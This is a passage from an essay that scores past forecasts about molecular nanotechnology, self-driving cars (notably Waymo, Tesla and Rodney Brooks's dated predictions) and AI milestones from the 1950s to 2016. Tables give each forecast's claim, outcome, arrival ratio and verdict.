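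Defenders can also say that nobody funded a serious attempt, as with the 1976 fusion plan. That is largely true of governments, although MIT Technology Review reported that a startup called Zyvex intended to build Drexler's assembler. Zyvex ended up selling other things. The lack of funding excuses Drexler's answer to Gore, which depended on funding, but not the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's dates, which had no such condition.

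| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Outcome | Arrival ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1986, reported by Moravec | Assemblers in under 50 years | None by 2026 (capability) | At least 0.8 | Open |
| Drexler | 1986 | Protein design needn't wait for structure prediction | New shape designed in 2003 (capability) | None | Right |
| Drexler | 1992 | Large-scale applications in 15 years, with support like biotechnology's | Not funded; none by 2026 (deployment) | Above 2.2 | Untested |
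| Drexler | 1993 | Devices that fit a million supercomputers in a pocket, around 2015 | None by 2026 (capability) | At least 1.5 | Wrong, too early |
| Drexler | 1994 | Nanotechnology in 10 to 20 years | None by 2026 (capability) | Above 2.1 | Wrong, too early |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Transformative nanotechnology by 2010 | None by 2026 (capability) | Above 2.4 | Wrong, too early |
| Smalley | 2001 | No assemblers, ever | None by 2026 (capability) | None | Open |
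| Smalley | 2003 | Very few reactions will work reliably | A handful by 2026 (capability) | None | Open |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2003 | Likely by 2015 | None by 2026 (capability) | Above 1.9 | Wrong, too early |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2003 | Almost certainly by 2020 | None by 2026 (capability) | Above 1.3 | Wrong, too early |
| Phoenix | 2003 | Within 30 years | None by 2026 (capability) | Above 0.7 | Open |
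| Drexler | 2003, reported by a listener | Perhaps within 50 years | None by 2026 (capability) | Above 0.4 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Advanced nanotechnology in 2025 | None by 2026 (capability) | Above 1 | Wrong, too early |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2008 | Almost certainly by 2020 to 2025 | None by 2026 (capability) | Above 1.2 | Wrong, too early |
| Burke | 2013 | Nano-fabricators common by 2042 | None by 2026 (deployment) | Above 0.4 | Open |

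## Self-driving cars

A self-driving car drives without a person at the controls, using cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Unlike Drexler's assemblers, these cars exist, and in late 2026 they carried passengers in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas with nobody in the driver's seat. But people still disagree about which forecasts came true, mainly because humans assist the cars remotely.

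### Four milestones

| Milestone | Kind | First reached |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless trip on a chosen route | Capability | October 2015, Austin |
| Public taxi service within one city | Capability | October 2020, outside Phoenix; June 2024, San Francisco |
| Service in many cities | Deployment | Ten cities in 2026 |
| Privately owned car that drives anywhere | Capability | Not reached |

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself along 20 kilometers of public freeway with people inside. Removing the human backup took another 28 years, until October 2015, when Google sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin alone in a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Google's project later became the company Waymo, which opened its driverless taxis to the public in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in October 2020 and in San Francisco in June 2024.

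Waymo served three cities at the end of 2024 and five at the end of 2025. In September 2026 it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives the new total as 13 metropolitan areas, while *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gives it as 14 cities. By November the counts ranged from 13 to 15. They may differ because a city can have service before everyone there can use it. *From the road* (Waymo, 2026) announced only in mid-October that anyone in San Diego and Tampa could hail a ride.

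Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, which makes it harder to earn a profit.

Freeways are still a problem for self-driving cars. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways. Three of its cars had entered a construction closure on US 101, according to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026). *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reports that another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. It was the second halt of the year, after similar incidents in May. The order covered only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides elsewhere.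 It had offered them in five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

As of January 2026, no company claimed to have a Level 5 car, meaning one that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions, according to Brooks (2026) in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

### What the remote helpers do

According to Brooks, Waymo relies on three groups of people. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote advisers don't steer or brake, but they tell a car what to do when its software is uncertain, for example to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers go out to fix small problems, such as a door that a passenger left open.

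A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much Waymo's cars depended on human advisers. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an adviser a request for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that the advisers fell behind, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

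Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need help on a normal day, but Brooks (2025) cited reports of remote advice every one to two miles. The company maintains that its technology is in control for the whole trip, according to a column carried by ArcaMax.

### The enthusiasts' dates

In March 2017 Brooks copied a list of executives' forecasts from a website that tracked them. The list is a fairly good sample because he chose it before most outcomes were known. By January 2022, the dates for 17 of its 23 forecasts had passed, and none had come true, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks 2022). Audi, for example, had forecast a fully autonomous car by 2017. By January 2026, 18 of the 20 forecasts on a shorter version of the list were due, and all 18 had failed.

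Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Waymo began giving rides to ordinary people near Phoenix in April 2017, about four years and seven months later, but with an employee behind the wheel. The arrival ratio is 0.9 if those rides count and 1.6 if Brin meant driverless ones. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son would not need a driver's license in four and a half years. The team missed this target, which was as much a goal as a forecast.

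Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service in 2021. It closed its self-driving venture in 2022 without producing such a car. In September 2016, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, forecast that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021.

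Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has made the most promises with specific dates. In 2015 he predicted that Tesla would have a fully autonomous car in 2018 and that regulators would approve it by 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). In April 2019 he said Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but there were none at the end of that year. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, recalled that he and the investor Kai-Fu Lee doubted the forecast and agreed to eat every such taxi on the road by then.

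*Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) noted that in July 2020 Musk forecast Level 5 by the end of the year, and that in December he moved full autonomy to 2021. In 2024 he expected Teslas to drive unsupervised in Texas and California in 2025. By Brooks's count, this was the eleventh year in a row that Musk had promised the same milestone for the following year. These promises are closer to one repeated forecast than to eleven independent errors, so counting each separately would make enthusiasts in general look worse than they were.

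Tesla started a small taxi service in Austin in 2025, but with an employee in the front passenger seat. Musk said in October that the service would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. In November he spoke of doubling the fleet, which would have brought it to about 60.

Some enthusiasts blamed delays on the pandemic. Brooks rejected this excuse, arguing that forecasters are too optimistic because they leave no room for unexpected trouble. He is right about any forecast that did not say it assumed no such trouble.

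Waymo's record is mixed. In 2018 it announced plans for up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in the first two years of production, enough for perhaps a million trips a day. By May 2025 it had about 1,500 cars. But it has kept its recent short-term promises. It opened in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 as planned, and in 2026 it opened in more than the five additional cities it had promised. These later forecasts were easier because Waymo already had a working service to copy.

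### Levy and Murnane's left turn

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers would find hard to take over. They argued that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it is hard to imagine discovering the rules a driver follows. Their doubts were reasonable at the time. In March 2004, the American military sponsored a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best entrant covered about 7 miles of a course more than 140 miles long.

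Five vehicles finished a similar race the next year, and by 2010 Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles with a person ready to take over. Taken literally, Levy and Murnane's argument applies only to programming a computer by writing out the rules. Engineers did not refute it, because they got around it, partly by training software on examples. But readers who took it to mean that computers would not drive in traffic for a long time were misled, since computers were doing so within a few years.

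Steven Shladover, a Berkeley engineer who had worked on automated vehicles for decades, forecast in 2016 that a car able to drive in every situation would not arrive until about 2075. He expected more limited systems much sooner, so Waymo's taxis don't contradict his forecast. Cringely (2019) made the much easier forecast that self-driving cars would not arrive that year, whatever Musk said, but it was still useful to anyone deciding whether to believe him.

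### Brooks's forecasts of 2018

The best record of dated predictions by a skeptic begins with Brooks's *My Dated Predictions* (2018). He thought technologists underestimate how long people take to adopt something that already works. His example was IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet. Engineers defined it in 1996, but 99 percent of traffic still used the old system in 2014. He also expected anything that existed only as a prototype to be a long way from wide use.

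He gave "no earlier than" dates for four stages of driverless taxi service:

- 2022 for a service in one major city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours
- 2025 for such services in ten major cities
- 2028 for such services in 50 of the 100 largest cities
- 2032 for a service in a major city that picks people up and drops them off anywhere, even if only within a limited area

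In a comment below the post, Brooks said he was "100% sure" that none of his "no earlier than" events would happen before their dates. He also wrote that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses" rather than demonstrations.

His forecasts about the number of cities have been excellent. Waymo reached ten cities in 2026, for an arrival ratio of 1.1. In January 2026 he argued that reaching 50 before 2028 would require Waymo to double its cities that year and then quintuple them in 2027. Waymo more than doubled its cities in 2026, but going from about 15 to 50 in 2027 would still be extraordinary. Some metropolitan areas contain several of the 100 largest cities (Chandler, for example, ranks 84th), so a literal count would be higher, though probably still far below 50. The 50-city forecast stays open until the end of 2027.

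The forecast for a first city is harder to judge. Brooks did not count Waymo's 2020 service in Chandler because Chandler is a suburb and remote staff oversaw the cars. In his review of 2022, he accepted a paid night service in San Francisco by Cruise, a General Motors company, as truly driverless, which would have made his forecast exactly right. He changed his mind after Cruise admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. His later scorecards also give the forecast date as 2021 instead of the original 2022, without explanation, but this doesn't affect the verdict.

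In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but that overall he had been "a little too optimistic." Some of his "no earlier than" forecasts were both correct and too optimistic. For example, he correctly predicted that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, but he had expected people to work on the idea, and they didn't. In 2022 he asked whether he deserved credit for such forecasts.

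### The 2032 forecast, scored twice

In January 2025 Brooks acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like what he had forecast for 2032, eight years early. Instead of marking the forecast wrong, he created a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but fall short of what companies had promised. He left this forecast out of his mid-2026 count of open driving forecasts, so he seems to regard it as settled.

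| | Arrival | Arrival ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting Waymo | 2024 | 0.43 | Wrong, too late |
| Not counting Waymo | None by late 2026 | Above 0.57 | Open |

His main reason for not counting Waymo is that its cars get remote help, which his original post did not mention. In January 2019 he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely." No company was then offering the public rides without a driver, so he did not invent the rule to explain away Waymo's success. But Waymo's remote advisers answer questions and suggest routes, which is different from operating a car.

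Brooks says he meant Level 4, a car that needs no human driver within a limited area, and that a car that relies on remote help doesn't qualify. Under the 2021 edition of the engineering standard that defines these levels, remote advice counts as assistance rather than driving, so a Level 4 car can use it.

Brooks has a stronger case on his original requirement that the service be a viable business. By his account, Waymo's revenue was running at about $350 million a year in late 2025, which does not show that it made a profit. In January 2023 he thought self-driving taxis were "decades away from profitability," according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*. He also complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house, so the locations are not fully arbitrary.

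Both readings are defensible, but counting Waymo seems fairer when judging capability. Someone who in 2018 planned around Brooks's date would have been surprised to see driverless cars picking up passengers all over San Francisco in 2024.

### The charge of rules lawyering

In calvinfo's Hacker News discussion *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, one reader accused Brooks of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. Another replied that a disengagement means a return to full manual control, so the figure leaves out remote advice. The first reader then conceded that a car needing help every 10 to 20 minutes would not be Level 4.

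A year earlier, sashank_1509 (2025) had objected that Brooks's standard was so vague that probably nothing Waymo did could meet it. Another reader in that discussion proposed that the cars were not really self-driving if they got help every mile or two, but that Brooks was wrong if they got it every 20 or 100 miles. This is a sensible test, but it requires knowing how often the cars get help, which Waymo doesn't publish.

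Brooks wrote in 2018 that people would claim his predicted events had already happened and that he would need to argue back. In mid-2026 he replied that companies had promised cars that drove themselves, so he deserved credit for doubting them. That is a fair criticism of the companies, but it doesn't make 2032 a good estimate of when people could ride without a driver.

In the same review, he decided to count services with remote helpers toward his 50-city forecast. To his credit, this made the forecast easier to prove wrong. But it also means he now counts the same taxis as driverless for one forecast and not for another.

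His AI forecasts give the critics a stronger example. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2022 he noted that the candidates, including the transformer networks behind today's chatbots, all seemed to derive from deep learning. He wrote that he would probably have to give himself a bad grade if nothing else emerged. Two years later he counted chatbots built on transformers as the next big thing and marked the forecast correct. He admits he did not foresee these language models.

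Brooks's robotics forecasts have done better. He expected that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home. In January 2026 he had seen neither. The reader who accused him of rules lawyering objected that he had excluded small four-legged robots from the second forecast partly because they were unsafe around children, a condition that was not in the original forecast. Brooks says he was too optimistic in expecting conversational agents with long-term context to be in use by 2025.

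### Which side came closer

The enthusiasts were closer on the first driverless trip, which Google made only 11 years after Levy and Murnane had found it hard to imagine how a computer could drive in traffic. They were also slightly closer on a taxi service within a major city. Waymo's San Francisco service opened to everyone three years after the date Ford had predicted and eight years before Brooks's, although Ford had no part in it. If Waymo doesn't count because it uses remote helpers, the skeptics were closer.

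The skeptics predicted the spread of service to many cities much better than the enthusiasts did. Brooks's date for service in ten cities was off by only a year, while self-driving cars provide only a small share of Lyft's rides ten years after Zimmer's forecast. The skeptics were also right to reject every early date for a car that can drive itself anywhere, though Shladover's date of 2075 could still prove much too late.

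| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Outcome | Arrival ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and Murnane | 2004 | Hard to imagine finding the rules for a left turn across traffic | Cars do it, partly with trained software (capability) | None | Disputed |
| Brin | 2012 | Ordinary people experience self-driving cars within 5 years | 2017 with safety drivers, 2020 without (capability) | 0.9 to 1.6 | Disputed |
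| Urmson | 2015 | Son won't need a license in 4.5 years | Not by then (deployment) | Above 1 | Wrong, too early |
| Musk | 2015 | Fully autonomous Tesla in 2018 | None by January 2026 (capability) | Above 3.3 | Wrong, too early |
| Ford | 2016 | Driverless ride-hailing cars in 2021 | None by 2026 (capability) | At least 2.0 | Wrong, too early |
| Zimmer | 2016 | Most Lyft rides self-driving within 5 years | Not by 2026 (deployment) | At least 2.0 | Wrong, too early |
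| Zimmer | 2016 | Private car ownership nearly over in major US cities by 2025 | Not by 2026 (deployment) | Above 1.1 | Wrong, too early |
| Shladover | 2016 | No car that drives in every situation until about 2075 | None by January 2026 (capability) | Above 0.1 | Open |
| Brooks | 2018 | Restricted taxi service in a major city no earlier than 2022 | Phoenix suburb in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 (capability) | 0.5 to 1.0 | Disputed |
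| Brooks | 2018 | Ten cities no earlier than 2025 | 2026, counting Waymo (deployment) | 1.1 | Right |
| Brooks | 2018 | 50 of the 100 largest cities no earlier than 2028 | 13 to 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026 (deployment) | Above 0.8 | Open |
| Brooks | 2018 | City taxi service with any pick-up point no earlier than 2032 | 2024, counting Waymo (capability) | 0.4 | Wrong, too late |
| Brooks | 2018 | The same forecast, not counting Waymo | None by 2026 (capability) | Above 0.5 | Open |
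| Cringely | 2019 | No self-driving cars in 2019 | Public service began in 2020 (capability) | 1.0 | Right |
| Musk | 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | None by then (deployment) | Above 1 | Wrong, too early |
| Musk | 2020 | Full autonomy in 2021 | None by January 2026 (capability) | Above 5 | Wrong, too early |
| Musk | 2024 | Unsupervised Teslas in Texas and California in 2025 | Not for customers by then (capability) | Above 1 | Wrong, too early |
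| Waymo | 2025 | Five more US cities in 2026 | At least eight by September 2026 (deployment) | 1.0 | Right |

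## Artificial intelligence forecasts from 1957 to 2019

AI researchers began predicting dates for milestones in the 1950s, when their best programs could barely play chess. The early enthusiasts' dates were off by large factors, and the skeptics who said that some things would never happen were also wrong.

### Simon and Newell's four forecasts

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet talk in Pittsburgh that he had written with his colleague Allen Newell, later published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, copied out its four forecasts. Within ten years:

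- a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them

The chess forecast is the easiest to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the arrival ratio is 4.0 (40 years instead of 10). Deep Blue never held the title, but the forecast made an exception for rules that barred computers from competing. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, for a ratio of 3.9. Humans had posed the problem, so a literal reading of "discover" would give a later date. Critics had not accepted computer music by 1967.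 The psychology forecast is disputed because many psychologists came to describe the mind as processing information, and it is unclear how much of that counts.

Simon and Newell had little evidence for their chess date. Their own program, written with Cliff Shaw, lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Some early researchers believed that anyone who built a machine that mastered chess would have found the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess, so even a correct date for chess would have been a poor guide to when machines would reach general intelligence.

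### Human-level machines

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Muehlhauser (2016), in a separate study of past AI forecasts, traced it to 1960, though people often date it to a 1965 book. Muehlhauser doubted that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face service.

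That context doesn't make the forecast correct, because comparative advantage only determines who should do a job. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary is still better off hiring one. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do all the work, even if people went on doing some of it more economically. Machines still can't do all human manual work in 2026, so the ratio is at least 3.3.

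Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. If a generation is 30 years, he was wrong. Someone who thinks the AI systems of the mid-2020s fit his description would put the ratio of actual to predicted time at about 2.

In November 1970, *Life* magazine attributed a more extreme forecast to Minsky, quoting him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years." The quotation is too doubtful to count against him. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter, Brad Darrach, misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald," and described the robot as nearly ready to explore the Moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent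 system might take from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying so before 1977.

In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

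These men were not typical of their field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years. No computer had clearly reached that level by 2022, so the largest group was right.

### What Dreyfus got right

Some scientists doubted the early dates at the time. When Minsky offered a bet in 1961 on what an existing IBM computer could eventually do, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected nothing very spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells within a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He was right. Such networks did not produce their most striking results until the 2010s.

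Dreyfus made the most detailed case, and his claims about particular programs were mostly accurate. He described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. In 1960, for example, Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved geometry theorems, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but they were not. Dreyfus also found that a "new" geometry proof, which one reviewer said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, dated from about 300 AD. His claim that no program could play even amateur chess was soon outdated, as an MIT program beat him in 1967.

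His claims about what computers could never do were much weaker. He argued that people use three abilities that no one could program into a digital computer: keeping things at the edge of awareness, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He said activities that needed these abilities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort," for which the only prototype was the brain. These activities included chess and understanding ordinary language, both of which digital computers now do.

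Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by pointing out that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the time, in which people wrote out the rules. On that reading, Dreyfus claimed only that those methods would fail, and he was largely right about language, which computers handled well only after they learned from huge numbers of examples. But the defense fails for chess, because Deep Blue relied on search and rules that people had largely written or tuned.

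### Lighthill's 25 years

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) divides the research into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mainly of building robots. Lighthill called progress in speech recognition and translation very disappointing, and progress on the bridge worse. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lighthill report*, he expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, work on the models would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the bridge.

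The last forecast was wrong, because researchers were still building general-purpose robots in 1998. Lighthill's criticism of existing work was fairer, but it helped lead the British government to end support for AI at all but two universities, and confidence in the field stayed low for almost a decade. As with fusion, the budget cuts make the later lack of progress weaker evidence for the skeptic.

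### Levy's bet

Lighthill consulted several people, including David Levy, a Scottish chess champion who had bet money on the progress of computer chess. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy beat McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet him £500 that he was wrong. Their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Others joined later, bringing the total to £1,250.

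Levy won the deciding match in Toronto in 1978, beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4½ to 1½, though it won one game and drew another. He beat a stronger program in 1984 but lost 0–4 in December 1989 to Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue. Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* notes that he had not competed seriously for more than ten years, so the match may have exaggerated the gap. But Deep Thought had beaten a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988.

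| Length of bet from August 1968 | Levy's result |
|---|---|
| 10 years | Won |
| 20 years | Would have won, on the matches he played |
| 25 years | Would have lost |

McCarthy's forecast has an arrival ratio of 2.1, much better than Simon and Newell's, partly because he chose an easier opponent and partly because he made it 11 years later.

Levy's longer-range forecast was less accurate. In 1973 he was "tempted to speculate" that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Programs don't receive the title, but they had passed that strength by 1988. By 1979 he had changed his mind. In an interview excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he said he was now certain that a computer would be a "terrifyingly good world champion." In 1974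 he had been impressed when a program gave up a piece for a long-term advantage just after he told the audience it wouldn't.

Winter's *Chess and Computers* collects forecasts by other chess players. In a 1963 television discussion, the Soviet grandmaster Yuri Averbakh expected machines to compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years; it took 25. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, said on the same program that a machine could never play better than a man. That year the writers I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg thought humans would probably keep the championship "for centuries to come" unless someone built a fantastically fast computer. Engineers later built one. In 1989 Kasparov said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!", but he lost to Deep Blue in 1997.

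### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used 257 predictions made since 1950 to test whether experts forecast AI any better than other people. Of these, 95 gave a timeframe for human-level AI, which Armstrong reduced to a single date. Of the 62 predictions by people they classed as experts, 21 (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 13 of 33 (39 percent) by non-experts. They concluded that experts showed no special skill. They also found little support for the idea that people expect AI just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

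The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each prediction was justified, not who made it. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong recalculated the figures. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities.)

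| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a lot, although the numbers are small. The differences don't show who was more accurate. Also, people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that 15 failed predictions had much the same spread of waiting times as the whole collection, and inferred that recent forecasters were probably repeating the old mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that this doesn't follow, because short forecasts come due first and are therefore overrepresented among the failures. Compared directly in a cleaned version of the data, predictions from before and after 2000 have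 similar waiting times, but all six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, expecting AI in under 30 years.

Forecasters who keep putting AI about twenty years away may be ignoring the evidence, but someone who thinks AI has the same chance of arriving each year will also always give the same median wait. The collection also overstates how soon people expected AI. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* finds that surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people.

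### How often was AI overhyped?

Skeptics often argue that enthusiasts have repeatedly promised human-level AI and failed, so people should discount the latest promises. To test this argument, Muehlhauser read histories of the field and tracked down the original forecasts. He found one clear period of optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. Researchers then became more cautious, and the collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

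The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task. Some worked well, including one that configured computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. At the height of the boom, senior researchers warned about inflated expectations, and at a 1984 panel they introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared.

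If Muehlhauser is right, forecasts about human-level AI had one large failure up to the 1980s, and one failure is a weak basis for a general rule. An investor worried about commercial promises can fairly count the 1980s as a second failure. Muehlhauser calls his study incomplete, and the forecasts available to him were not diverse. About 70 percent came from early AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, or one series of interviews.

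### Go

After Deep Blue's victory, skeptics turned to Go, a board game with far more possible moves. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at it. By early 2014, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone could beat a professional if it started with four extra stones on the board. That May, *Wired* asked Coulom when a machine would win without a head start. He said maybe ten years, but that he did not like making predictions.

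Seventeen months later, in October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016 and described it as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, still expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1 that March, but he lost 4–1.

Coulom had good reason to expect slow progress from programs like his own, which judged positions mostly by playing out large numbers of semi-random games. AlphaGo instead combined search with neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself. The one public warning came in December 2014, when researchers, including several at DeepMind, reported a network that could predict 55 percent of strong players' moves. Someone who updated Coulom's estimate after reading that paper might have had a year's notice of AlphaGo.

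| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Outcome | Arrival ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer chess champion within 10 years | 1997 (capability) | 4.0 | Wrong, too early |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Important new theorem within 10 years | 1996 at the earliest (capability) | At least 3.9 | Wrong, too early |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Music that critics value within 10 years | Not by 1967 (capability) | Above 1 | Wrong, too early |
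| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Most psychology theories based on programs within 10 years | Depends on what counts (deployment) | None | Disputed |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines able to do any human work within 20 years | Not by 2026 (capability) | At least 3.3 | Wrong, too early |
| Gelernter | 1960 | Interesting theorems in number theory in 3 years | Not by 1963 (capability) | Above 1 | Wrong, too early |
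| Good | 1962 | Explosion of machine-led progress in 1978 | Not by then (capability) | Above 1 | Wrong, too early |
| Averbakh | 1963 | Machines compete with grandmasters in about 35 years | 1988 (capability) | 0.7 | Right |
| Smyslov | 1963 | No machine will play chess better than a man | 1997 (capability) | 0 | Wrong, too late |
| Horowitz and Rothenberg | 1963 | Humans keep the chess title for centuries, without far faster computers | Computers became far faster (capability) | None | Untested |
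| Shannon | 1963 | Little that is spectacular from neural networks for 10 to 20 years | Mostly from the 2010s (capability) | Above 1 | Right |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | Digital computers can't master chess or ordinary language | They do both (capability) | 0 | Wrong, too late |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | The same claim, limited to the methods of the time | Held for language, failed for chess (capability) | None | Disputed |
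| Minsky | 1967 | AI substantially solved within a generation | Not by 1997 (capability) | Above 1 | Wrong, too early |
| McCarthy and Michie | 1968 | Program beats Levy within 10 years | 1989 (capability) | 2.1 | Wrong, too early |
| Levy | 1968 | No program beats him within 10 years | 1989 (capability) | 2.1 | Right |
| Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine in 1994, give or take 10 years | None by 2026 (capability) | Above 2.3 | Wrong, too early |
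| Minsky, as quoted in *Life* | 1970 | Average human intelligence in 3 to 8 years | Not by 1978; he denied saying it (capability) | Above 1 | Disputed |
| Levy | 1973 | No program of International Master strength before 2000 | 1988 (capability) | 0.6 | Wrong, too late |
| Lighthill | 1973 | Researchers abandon general robot building within 25 years | Still active in 1998 (deployment) | Above 1 | Wrong, too early |
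| Kasparov | 1989 | No machine will ever beat him | 1997 (capability) | 0 | Wrong, too late |
| Hut | 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or more until computers beat humans at Go | 2016 (capability) | 0.2 | Wrong, too late |
| Coulom | 2014 | Go program beats professionals without a head start in about 10 years | 2015 (capability) | 0.1 | Wrong, too late |

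## Artificial intelligence forecasts from 2020 to 2026

Few AI forecasters before 2020 gave probabilities. From 2021 on, the organizers of contests, surveys and panels asked hundreds of people for numerical forecasts with set deadlines, so this part of the record depends less on which remarks people remembered.

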